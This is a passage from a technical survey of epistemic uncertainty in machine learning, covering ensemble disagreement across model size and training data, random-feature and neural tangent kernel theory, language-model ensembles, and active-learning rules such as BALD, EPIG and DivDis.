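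Each member of the ensemble has its own B and A, but the procedure is otherwise the same. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) applies the method to Mistral-7b, which has about 7 billion parameters, and treats the ensemble as an approximate posterior for the fine-tuned model.

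All members share the same pretrained weights, so their disagreement reflects only what fine-tuning leaves open. The variance ratios that D'Amour and colleagues report for their BERT experiments suggest that the pretraining seed accounted for about 26% of the variance in gender associations on the pronoun task and about 16% of the variance on HANS. Five pretrained models are too few for precise figures, but an ensemble built on any one of them would have missed this variance.

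### Models too expensive to train twice

The developer of a very large model usually has only one pretraining run, which is one draw from the possible outcomes. Repeating a smaller version can show which conclusions depend on the draw. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a first phase of training on artificial data helps language models with 3 billion parameters. The experiments used about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat in full, but the most important setting was run with three seeds. The effect on each category of practical task had the same sign with all three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested that the first phase either hurt or helped.

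van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten larger Llama-2 models, each with 7 billion parameters, which another group trained and whose intermediate versions are not public. They also tested whether small models can help identify bad runs of larger ones. A statistical model of training, fitted to runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, identified the two outliers at 410 million. But it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation, and with ten runs the result depends largely on those two outliers.

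Single runs can also give a wrong impression of how ability grows with model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition fell into two clusters, one that handled longer numbers well and one that did not. If, for example, the probability of landing in the good cluster rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes, training one model at each size has a 64% chance of showing a single sudden jump from bad to good, even though the average improves smoothly.

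A comparison between two models therefore has to account for variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test for medical imaging. In its simulations, this raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another. If a model has been trained only once, the size of the variation has to be estimated from other models, and that estimate may not apply to it.

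### What repeated training misses

An ensemble samples only the networks that an optimizer finds, which may be a small part of the networks that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues' construction includes networks that fit every training image and get every test image wrong, but ordinary training doesn't return them. In the COMPAS data, trained logistic regressions missed most of the conflicts that a direct search found. A hundred networks can therefore agree on a prediction that the data and the model class leave open, even though disagreement between two good networks is enough to prove that it is open.

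D'Amour and colleagues say that their experiments underestimate the problem because most varied only the seed. Developers also choose an optimizer, a learning rate, a batch size and a way to represent the data, often for convenience. Different choices might give equally good test scores but different behaviour. Varying these choices as well as the seed would give a wider sample, but it would still contain only trained networks.

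Detecting rare outcomes takes many training runs. If 5% of seeds produce a network that treats some input differently, an ensemble of five has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of missing that outcome. With 100 runs, the chance falls to 0.6%.

Averaging can also hide the better answer. On the swapped sentences in HANS, the average copy of BERT was right only 19% of the time, so a vote among the copies would usually be wrong, even though some copies did much better than others. D'Amour and colleagues recommend choosing among the networks with tests designed for the intended use, or averaging only those that pass. Neither approach can correct mistakes that all the networks share. In the standard test for BERT, all 100 copies got 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong, though some of those questions were arguably mislabeled.

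## Experiments on model size: measured disagreement shrinks as networks grow

When researchers measured disagreement in ensembles of neural networks, it usually fell as the networks grew. One might expect it to rise, and Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) give the usual reason in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, which is that a model with more parameters has more ways to fit the data. The regression formula from Bayesian theory also implies a rise if every coefficient has the same prior.

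### Larger networks that disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They varied the number of neurons and the number of training examples. On MNIST, larger networks disagreed less for any given training set. On CIFAR-10, they expected large networks trained on few examples to disagree most, but those networks disagreed very little. They called this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". It also appeared when they used Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy did not drop in the large networks, so overfitting doesn't explain the result.

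Fellaji and colleagues then counted how often disagreement rose from one network size to the next. The smallest network had 128 neurons in its first hidden layer and 64 in its second, and the largest had 2,048 and 1,024. The training sets ranged from 0.5% to 100% of the available examples. For CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a pretrained network first turned each image into a list of features. The percentages for each data set are based on 52 comparisons.

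| Share of size steps with more disagreement | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| "Conflictual" ensemble | 96% | 98% | 100% |

Fellaji and colleagues blame a poor approximation of the posterior. They prove that under the exact posterior, new data reduce the mutual information on average, which was not always true of ordinary ensembles. But the proof doesn't cover changes in network size. Even an exact posterior can show less disagreement in a larger class, as in the earlier example where six additional models all predicted "positive". So the low percentages in the table, though surprising, don't by themselves prove that the ensembles are wrong.

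### Training networks to disagree

The conflictual ensemble contains one network for each of the ten classes. The network for class c minimizes the sum, over all training examples, of

−log p(correct label) − λ log p(c).

With λ = 0.05, the extra term has the same effect as adding one made-up example of class c for every 20 real ones. Ten networks trained on the same data are therefore each biased towards a different class. Averaged over all network and training-set sizes, mutual information was 0.245 on MNIST, compared with 0.014 for an ordinary ensemble, and 0.507 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.102. Accuracy was also slightly higher than for ordinary ensembles.

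The loss itself creates at least some of this extra disagreement, though some could also be uncertainty that ordinary ensembles miss. Suppose that the training data are unlimited and that a certain image always has the label 3. The network for class 3 gives that label a probability of 1. Each of the other nine reaches its lowest loss by giving it 1/1.05, or 95.2%, and giving the remaining 4.8% to its own class. Even with unlimited data and a completely certain label, the mutual information among the ten networks is therefore 0.14 bits, several times the average for ordinary ensembles on MNIST.

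If the loss mainly recovered missing uncertainty, disagreement should also become a better guide to errors. Fellaji and colleagues measured how well mutual information separated wrong predictions from right ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. The conflictual ensemble scored slightly lower than the ordinary one on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and clearly lower on SVHN (78.2% against 82.6%). It detected unfamiliar images better when trained on CIFAR-10 (74.2% against 69.1%) but worse when trained on MNIST.

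The loss improved the averaged probabilities. On CIFAR-10, for example, the Brier score fell from 0.589 to 0.528. When networks lean towards different classes, their average is less confident, which helps if the original networks were overconfident. Fellaji and colleagues designed the loss to produce disagreement when data are scarce, but they do not know why it also makes disagreement grow with network size.

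### Why averages agree

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that disagreement shrinks because a wide network, which adds up the outputs of many units, may already act as an ensemble that averages many smaller models. Two wide networks would then disagree less than two small ones, because averaging cancels some of the differences between individual models.

If the networks' predictions for an input vary independently with variance v, the average of M networks has variance v/M. For small differences, mutual information is proportional to this variance, so it also shrinks as 1/M.

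The same happens with large differences. Suppose that half of all networks are certain that an input is positive and half are certain that it is negative. Single networks then have a mutual information of 1 bit. If we average them in random pairs, half of the pairs predict 0.5 and the rest predict 0 or 1, which leaves 0.5 bits of disagreement between pairs. This falls to 0.22 bits for groups of four and 0.06 for groups of twelve. The disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them always add up to the full 1 bit, so with groups of twelve, 0.94 bits are inside the groups, where comparing their averages can't detect them.

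Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He compared the same 24 networks singly, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. On photographs of house numbers, the groups' average predictions disagreed less as the groups grew, and the disagreement became a worse signal that the photographs were unfamiliar. Part of the drop comes from having fewer groups to compare, since the measured variance of two averages is typically only half of the true variance. Random forests also disagreed less with each other as Kirsch added trees to each forest.

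He then trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at different widths, the narrowest with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The last column shows how well mutual information separates the digits from the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, which the networks had never seen. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Detection of clothing |
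|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

As the networks widened, disagreement about digits fell by three quarters, while accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement about clothing fell by only half, so the ratio of clothing disagreement to digit disagreement rose from about six to more than eleven. Detection of clothing still improved slightly, because it depends only on how the images rank by disagreement. A fixed alarm threshold chosen for the narrow networks would miss many more pictures of clothing in the wide ones, but a threshold adjusted to each width would work at least as well as before.

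### Looking for sub-models in one network

If a wide network is an average of smaller models, it should be possible to extract those models from it. Kirsch took one MNIST network at 64 times the basic width and searched for ten sub-networks inside it. For each sub-network, a program learned which rows and columns of the weight matrices to keep, without changing the weights. It favoured selections that fitted the training data and differed from each other. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width.

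This shows that one network can contain several working models with different predictions. It is weaker evidence that the full network averages those predictions, because the search rewarded differences between sub-networks and may find diverse ones even in a network that doesn't work like an ensemble. The entropy of the sub-networks' average prediction was also worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

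Larger image classifiers such as ResNet-152 compute features for each region of a picture and average them before choosing a label. Kirsch skipped the averaging to get a separate prediction for each region, which gives 49 predictions for a 7 × 7 grid. Disagreement among the regions helped to identify unreliable predictions in some tests, but calibration was generally worse. Two regions may also disagree because one contains a dog and the other only grass, which has little to do with uncertainty about the right model. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and accepts that they don't prove implicit ensembling.

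### Random features: an ensemble equals one very wide model

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) proves the link between width and averaging for a simpler kind of model, the random feature model, which resembles a neural network in which only the last layer learns. The model computes D random functions of the input and predicts a weighted sum of their outputs. If D is larger than the number of examples N, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the setting with the smallest sum of squares. In an ensemble, each model has its own random functions.

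The case of a single training example shows the effect of width. Let its target be 1, and let the random functions have Gaussian outputs with a correlation of ρ between the training input and a new input. Each function's output at the new input is then ρ times its output at the training input, plus an independent random part. After training, the model predicts ρ plus noise, and the noise has mean zero and variance

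(1 − ρ²) / (D − 2).

With ρ = 0.9, the predictions scatter around 0.9 with a variance of 0.019 for models with 12 functions and 0.0019 for models with 102. An infinitely wide model predicts exactly 0.9, as does the average of infinitely many models with 12 functions each.

Dern and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any number of examples, as long as D exceeds N, and under weak conditions on the random functions. The variance in the ensemble is therefore

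average of (one model's prediction − infinitely wide model's prediction)².

The ensemble's disagreement measures how much the predictions would typically change if its models were infinitely wide. As the models get wider, that change shrinks toward zero, and so does the disagreement.

For Gaussian features, the ensemble variance equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process multiplied by a factor that is the same for all inputs and shrinks as 1/(D − N − 1). The ensemble therefore ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, but the size of its variance depends on the width, while the posterior variance in the example with ρ = 0.9 is 0.19 at every width. For more realistic features, even the ranking can be wrong. In an experiment with six training points and 200 features of a kind common in neural networks, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance varied across inputs in clearly different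 ways.

Jain and Bates take a more favourable view of ensembles. Most of the uncertainty in their networks came from the random seed, so they suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. In random feature models, a bigger ensemble and a wider model remove the same noise, but neither adds information about what the training data do not determine.

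The theorem doesn't fully carry over to language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* compared ensembles with increasingly large single models on a fixed amount of text, and estimated that the ensembles approach a significantly lower loss. The two limits would be the same if an infinite ensemble and an infinitely large model were equivalent. A likely reason they differ is the strong penalty on large weights used in training these language models. Dern and colleagues prove exact equality only without such a penalty, and approximate equality when it is small.

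### The scale of the starting weights

Ordinary networks start from random weights instead of zero, and some of this randomness remains after training. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on one example, with the input (1, 0). Gradient descent changes only the first weight, because the second has no effect on the fit. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the trained model's predictions for the new input (0.6, 0.8) have variance 0.8²α² = 0.64α².

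Young proves the general formula for linear models with more weights than examples and no noise:

ensemble variance = α² · ‖Px‖².

Here Px is the part of the new input x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and ‖Px‖² is its squared length. With a prior of standard deviation τ, the Bayesian posterior variance is τ² · ‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the posterior's, a factor the modeller sets when choosing the starting weights. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 models per ensemble, the formula was typically accurate to within 2%.

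The formula also shows why size alone doesn't determine the disagreement. If the inputs have d uncorrelated coordinates, each with an average square of 1, then ‖Px‖² averages d − n, where n is the number of examples. The table gives the resulting variance for n = 20 and three ways to scale the starting weights.

| Variance of each starting weight | 60 weights | 600 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 580 |
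| 1/d | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1/d² | 0.011 | 0.0016 |

The class grows in the same way in every row. Depending on the starting weights, the disagreement rises steeply, rises slightly or shrinks.

Longer training can also remove disagreement without any gain in knowledge. In one experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem where the training data contain no information about the label of a new input. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats, but the ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.231 after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. It fell because all eight networks learned to give the same cautious probability.

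### Do infinitely wide networks become identical?

Kirsch connects implicit ensembling to the theory of very wide networks. He writes that infinitely wide networks with the same architecture converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights. This is true only if the networks output zero for every input before training, or if training cancels their initial outputs.

For training with squared error, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that the function of an infinitely wide network still has a Gaussian distribution at the end of training. As *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) sets out, the final function has an explicit formula. With one training input x₁ and target y, it is

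final f(x) = starting f(x) + q · (y − starting f(x₁)),

where q is how strongly a correction at x₁ carries over to x. Suppose that the starting outputs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two inputs, and that q = 0.8. The variance of the final prediction is then

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8² = 0.20.

This formula already assumes infinite width, so adding neurons can't reduce the variance it gives. The random feature models lose all their variance in this limit because their weights start at zero.

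At finite width, q also varies from one network to the next. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this variation disappears as the width increases, which leaves the random starting function as the only source of disagreement. Kirsch's results on MNIST fit this pattern, since disagreement fell as the networks widened to 32 times the basic width and then barely changed. But his networks were classifiers, which the squared-error formula doesn't cover. In a small regression test, *Neural Tangent Kernel* compared ten networks of width 50 with ten of width 1,000 after training on four points. Both sets had about the mean and variance that the theory gives for infinite width.

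The remaining variance isn't generally a Bayesian posterior variance either. According to *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), it can be one only if the kernel for the starting functions is a multiple of the kernel for training. In the example, the kernels match if q is also 0.9, and the variance then equals the posterior variance of 0.19.

### Other architectures and methods

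The direction of the trend also depends on the method. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared ResNets with 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty rose with size under IVON, a mean-field variational method, but not under Monte Carlo dropout. They consider the rise the expected result and suspect a problem with dropout. However, the rise under IVON may also come from the approximation, since mean-field methods can overstate uncertainty more as weights are added.

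In vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, epistemic uncertainty measured with dropout fell as the models grew, at every depth tested. A suggested explanation is that larger transformers have smoother internal representations, so switching off random units changes their predictions less.

Even networks of standard size can agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied such networks for linked data, such as molecules or citations between papers. Separately trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. The study attributes this partly to smoothing, in which a network mixes each item's features with those of its neighbours.

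### Better predictions with less disagreement

Disagreement can shrink without making a model's probabilities worse. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Kirsch cites evidence that larger models are often better calibrated, and suggests that implicit ensembling may be why, since explicit ensembles also tend to be well calibrated.

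Calibration and disagreement measure different things, however. If several language models had learned exactly how common each word is and nothing else, they would be perfectly calibrated. They would also agree completely, much as real models do early in training. A large model can therefore be well calibrated and still have a great deal of epistemic uncertainty that its ensemble doesn't show.

How well disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the network. Fellaji and Pennerath found that it worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on little data did worse than chance, because they disagreed less about unfamiliar images of house numbers than about ordinary test images. Small networks trained on a lot of data had the same problem.

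### Tests on language models

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026), Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo tested how disagreement changes with model size in several families of public language models and in small models of their own. The models in some ensembles differed only by random seed, while those in others, such as pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, also differed in their training.

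Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define disagreement by how much averaging improves the models' predictions. Suppose that two models each have a loss of 1.00, their ensemble has a loss of 0.96, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0.80 because text is never fully predictable. Each model then has 0.20 of avoidable loss, and the ensemble removes 0.04 of it, which they call the visible part. The other 0.16 is invisible because it includes errors that the models share. They mostly combine models by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to total 1. With this method, the visible part depends only on how far apart the models' predictions are.

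The visible part of the avoidable loss shrank slowly with the number of parameters N, roughly as N^(−γ) with γ between 0.08 and 0.20, so it was 17% to 37% smaller in a model ten times as large. Mutual information followed a similar trend. The invisible part shrank faster in all six families. For models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, a tenfold increase in size cut the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. At these rates, if the visible part is 20% of the avoidable loss at one size, it is about 23% at ten times that size.

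By this measure, disagreement captures a larger share of what larger models have yet to learn, even though they disagree less. The loss of a perfect model is unknown, however, and some plausible values make the growth in this share small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the avoidable loss for individual passages by comparing each model with a much larger one. For the bigger public models, disagreement ranked passages by this estimate better than the entropy of a single model's prediction did. However, the much larger model may share errors with the models compared with it.

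Most of the ensembles still predicted worse than a single model with the same total number of parameters, although the gap generally narrowed with size. On specialized data, such as chess games and chemical formulas, some ensembles overtook the single model.

Models also disagreed less when they shared part of their training. In one test, some of the small models continued from the same partly trained model and saw the remaining data in different orders. The later they branched off, the less they disagreed. A curve fitted to these results predicts that sharing the first half of training would remove about 63% of the disagreement between independent models. LoRA ensembles, which train only small sets of added weights, disagreed a quarter to half as much as full models that branched off at the same late point.

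Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried adding a reward for disagreement to the training loss, similar to the conflictual loss. This increased disagreement at every model size, but the individual models got worse by nearly as much as averaging helped, so the ensemble's predictions hardly improved.

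## What more data can settle, and which data to collect

Young disputes the common claim that enough data would remove all epistemic uncertainty. The claim holds only if the true model is in the hypothesis class and the data can distinguish it from the other models in the class.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the claim for a finite or countable list of models. The posterior weight of the true model tends to 1 as the number of examples grows, provided that the true model has nonzero prior weight, no two models give the same probabilities to the data, and the examples are independent draws from the true model.

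How quickly the odds shift towards the true model depends on how much its predictions differ from its rival's. On average, each example raises the log-odds in favour of the true model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For a fair coin and a rival that gives heads a probability of 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204 per toss. After 1,000 tosses the log-odds have risen by an average of 20.4, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 700 million. If two models give every example the same probability, the divergence is zero and the odds never change.

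If the true model is missing from the class, the posterior settles on the models closest to it. In the earlier coin example, where both models were wrong, the uncertainty disappeared while the prediction got worse. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, treat a wrong model class as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty that persists with infinite data. They do the same for a change in conditions between training and use, and note that many methods don't report more uncertainty after such a change.

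### A bit that training data cannot remove

Young's counterexample satisfies the first condition but not the second. Every training input is 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. The task is to predict the label at input 1, which is determined by a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

A million training examples are coin flips independent of J, so both values of J fit them equally well. Each value keeps a weight of 1/2, and the mutual information measure stays at 1 bit. A single label at input 1 reveals J and reduces the measure to zero.

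The measure counts this bit as epistemic. The textbook definition doesn't, because more training data can't remove it. But it isn't aleatoric either, since anyone who knew J would have no uncertainty left. Young concludes that the measure and the definition contradict each other, and proposes three kinds of uncertainty:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if J is known
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source removes
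- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source removes

If 10% of the labels at input 1 are wrong, for example, the 1 bit of total uncertainty consists of 0.469 aleatoric bits and 0.531 mechanism-reducible bits. One label at input 1 cuts the mechanism-reducible part to 0.211 bits on average, and further labels reduce it towards zero.

The result can matter in practice even when some of the data is useful. Suppose that one training input in 1,000 is a 1 and that its label has no noise. The expected uncertainty after n examples is 0.999ⁿ bits, which is 0.37 after 1,000 examples and 0.007 after 5,000. Young proves more generally that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of useful ones.

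Many researchers would reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction, but argues that many systems act on the narrower reading. In this example, a program that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of its usual data would collect more coin flips. Calibration tests wouldn't expose this flaw, because a model that gives each label at input 1 a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated over many problems of this kind.

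### When more data raise the measure

The proof by Fellaji and colleagues that new data never raise the measure on average depends on an assumption. Let Y be the label to predict, Y′ a new training label and θ the unknown model. The average fall in the measure is

I(Y; Y′) − I(Y; Y′ | θ),

where I is mutual information. The amount before the minus sign is what the new label tells a learner about Y. The amount after it is what the new label would still tell someone who already knew the right model. If labels are independent once the model is known, that amount is zero, so the difference can't be negative.

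A single surprising label can still raise the measure. Suppose that model A has 90% of the weight and model B has 10%, and that they predict opposite labels for Y with certainty, so the disagreement is 0.469 bits. If the next training label had a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B, the models end up with equal weights and the disagreement rises to 1 bit. But this label had a probability of only 18% under the weighted average of the two models, and the other label would have reduced the disagreement to 0.095 bits. The average over the two labels, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.26 bits, well below the starting value.

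Young gives an example in which even the average rises. J now selects one of two Gaussian processes that behave identically at inputs from −3 to 3, where all the training data lie, but differ in how strongly the function varies outside that range. For a prediction at 4, the measure rose with every increase in the amount of data, from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32.

The theorem by Fellaji and colleagues assumes that labels are independent given the unknown, but Young's Gaussian-process example does not, even though Young's general definition of a prediction problem does. In the example, J identifies only the process the function came from, so labels at nearby inputs still carry information about each other once J is known. If the unknown included the whole function, the theorem would apply and the measure could not rise on average.

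In a simpler case from Young, a hidden bit J and a label Y are independent coin flips, and a sensor reports whether they are equal. Before the report, knowing J doesn't help to predict Y, so the measure is zero and Y's one bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. After the report, knowing J would reveal Y, so the same bit counts as epistemic. The total stays at 1 bit. New data can't raise the total on average, so any average rise in the epistemic part comes with at least as large an average fall in the aleatoric part.

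### Do the estimates fall in practice?

Fellaji and colleagues also counted how often a larger training set reduced the measured disagreement. For deep ensembles, disagreement fell in 100% of steps on MNIST, 88% on SVHN and 42% on CIFAR-10. For their conflictual ensembles, the figures were 100%, 97% and 98%, in the same order.

Their explanation, that the posterior is poorly approximated, is more convincing here than for network size because their theorem covers new data. But the theorem averages over new labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If the prior or the likelihood is wrong, real labels that the model considers improbable may occur more often than its predictions imply, and even an exact posterior could then show rising disagreement.

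Other tests used artificial data, for which the true probabilities are known. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on points in a plane, with 250 to 10,000 training examples. As the training set grew, average uncertainty on ordinary test points fell or stayed level for five of the methods, including deep ensembles. It rose for evidential deep learning, in which a single network predicts its own uncertainty. Far from the training data, ensembles and dropout gave uncertainty estimates near zero at every sample size, so an estimate can stay stable as data are added and still be wrong.

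Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth*, tested models that classify the members of a network, such as papers connected by citations. As they grew artificial networks from 500 to 10,000 members, disagreement within ordinary ensembles did not fall consistently. In ensembles that also trained on resampled versions of the links, disagreement fell by 94%, 91% and 61% for three architectures on one of two kinds of artificial network. On the other kind, it fell less, and less regularly, for one of the three architectures. On the first kind, the disagreement due to resampling and the disagreement due to random seeds both shrank in the resampled ensembles as the network grew, although the seed differences in ordinary ensembles did not.

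Young turns the counterexample into a statistical test. If the training data can't bear on J, the measure never falls on average, so a significant fall shows that the data do bear on J. The test found no fall in any of the ten runs where the data were useless and a fall in all ten where they were useful. However, the test requires a measure computed from a known prior. Ensemble disagreement can't replace that measure, because disagreement may fall just from longer training.

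### Three causes of multiplicity

In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes of large Rashomon sets by their remedy. The statistical causes are small samples and noise. A straight line, a quadratic and a logarithmic curve may fit a few noisy points about equally well, but more points will eventually separate them.

More data of the same kind cannot remove structural causes of uncertainty. Parikh's main example is a treatment whose effect depends on something nobody measured. Suppose half of all patients chose to take a drug and 70% of them recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't take it. If everyone had taken the drug, the 35% of all patients who took it and recovered would still have recovered. Among the half who didn't take it, anywhere from none to all might have recovered, so the total lies between 35% and 85%. By the same reasoning, between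 25% and 75% would have recovered if nobody had taken it. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from −40 to +60 percentage points. A million more records of the same kind would not narrow this range, but an experiment that assigns the drug at random would. In Young's terms, the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible.

Some variation between models is procedural, meaning it comes from the training method. Two training runs may stop at different solutions because they started from different points, even if the problem has a single best solution. Better optimization or more computing power could remove this variation.

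The categories overlap, as Parikh acknowledges. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds serve as evidence for both structural and procedural causes. Parikh also counts different weight settings that compute the same function as structural, although the choice among them doesn't affect predictions.

Restricting the model class is a procedural choice that can enlarge or shrink the Rashomon set. If the restriction excludes the true model, many poor approximations may tie for best, as four linear rules did in the example by Marx and colleagues. The set shrinks if the restriction keeps the true model and removes the alternatives.

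### Choosing examples that split the models

When more data can help, some examples help much more than others. Suppose that 1,023 unlabelled points lie on a line and the class contains the 1,024 thresholds that separate them in different ways. A label for the middle point rules out half of the thresholds, whichever label it is. The middle of the remaining range halves them again, and so on:

1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

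Labeling ten well-chosen points identifies the right threshold. No method can guarantee this with fewer labels, because a yes-or-no label supplies at most 1 bit and choosing among 1,024 equally likely thresholds takes 10 bits. Labeling ten random points would leave about 170 thresholds on average, and identifying the right one would take about 680 random points.

When the number of thresholds doubles, the learner needs only one more label, because it can choose a point that splits the surviving thresholds evenly. The earlier class, in which each rule makes at most one point positive, has no such point. With 1,024 of these rules, a negative label removes only one, so if all the points are negative, the learner needs 1,023 labels to establish this, regardless of the order in which it chooses points.

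Intervals fall between these extremes. If the positive region contains ten neighbouring points, finding one of them may take 102 labels, one for every tenth point. Repeated halving then quickly locates both ends. Active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples to label, therefore needs more labels for a richer class mainly when the class adds rules that differ from the others on only a few inputs.

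The greedy strategy always picks the point that splits the version space most evenly by prior weight. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) cites a guarantee that the average number of labels it needs is at most a constant times log(1/p) times the number needed by the best possible strategy, where p is the smallest prior weight of any model. The number can still be large, because the guarantee is only relative to the best strategy. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) notes that for some collections of points, choosing which examples to label may save no labels.

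For most classes, the version space is too large to measure. Query by committee replaces it with a few models that fit the data and asks for labels where they disagree. If five of ten randomly drawn models predict positive, the label will probably remove about half of the version space. *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) describes a Bayesian version for numerical predictions, which chooses the input where the individual models differ most from their average.

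Halving relies on correct labels. A wrong first label permanently eliminates the true threshold. Posterior weights are safer because a wrong label only reduces the true model's weight, and later labels can restore it.

### The BALD rule and its critics

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* introduced BALD, a rule that chooses the input whose label has the highest mutual information with the model. With noise-free labels, this is the input that splits the posterior weight most evenly, so the rule generalizes halving. With noisy labels, it ignores inputs for which every model gives each label equal probability.

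The rule also saves computation. Calculating directly which input's label would most reduce uncertainty about the model requires updating the posterior for every candidate input and every possible label, which means 100,000 updates for 10,000 candidates and ten labels. Because mutual information is symmetric, *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* can instead compare the predictions of models drawn from the current posterior, without any updates.

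BALD gives equal weight to all information about the model, even if it is irrelevant to the predictions people need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes this criticism and proposes a different score, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). EPIG measures how much information a new label is expected to provide about the label of an input drawn at random from those people need predictions for. Suppose that one hidden bit decides the labels of photographs taken at night, another decides those taken by day, and users only submit daytime photographs. BALD gives both kinds of photograph a score of 1 bit, while EPIG gives the night photographs a score of zero.

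*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses EPIG with Gaussian processes. EPIG is especially simple for these models because the variance that remains after an observation doesn't depend on the observed value, so one can calculate the benefit of a measurement before making it.

Young derives a similar correction from the value of an observation Z for predicting Y:

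I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

This subtracts the information about J that Z would still provide once Y is known. If labels are independent given J, the difference equals I(Y; Z), the quantity that EPIG averages over the inputs that matter. If they aren't, the difference can be negative, and the new observation would then raise the epistemic measure.

*BatchBALD* (2019) notes that BALD was meant to choose one example at a time, with retraining after each label, but that users often take the highest-scoring examples as a batch. The examples in a batch can be redundant. If a collection contains 100 copies of one ambiguous photograph, BALD may score each copy at 1 bit, although all 100 labels together supply only 1 bit.

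Any of these scores also depends on the models used to compute it. In Young's counterexample, a learner with a correct posterior would request the label for input 1. If it instead used an ensemble whose members had all learned to predict 50% there, it would find no disagreement and might never request that label.

### Finding the alternatives first

One remedy is to train models to disagree where the data are ambiguous. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can succeed by recognizing either the animal or the background. A photograph of a cow in the desert would show which it had learned.

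Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the model. It has two stages:

1. Train one network with several output layers, or heads. Each head must fit the labelled data, while a penalty makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples as close to statistically independent as possible.
2. Ask for labels on the unlabelled examples where the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

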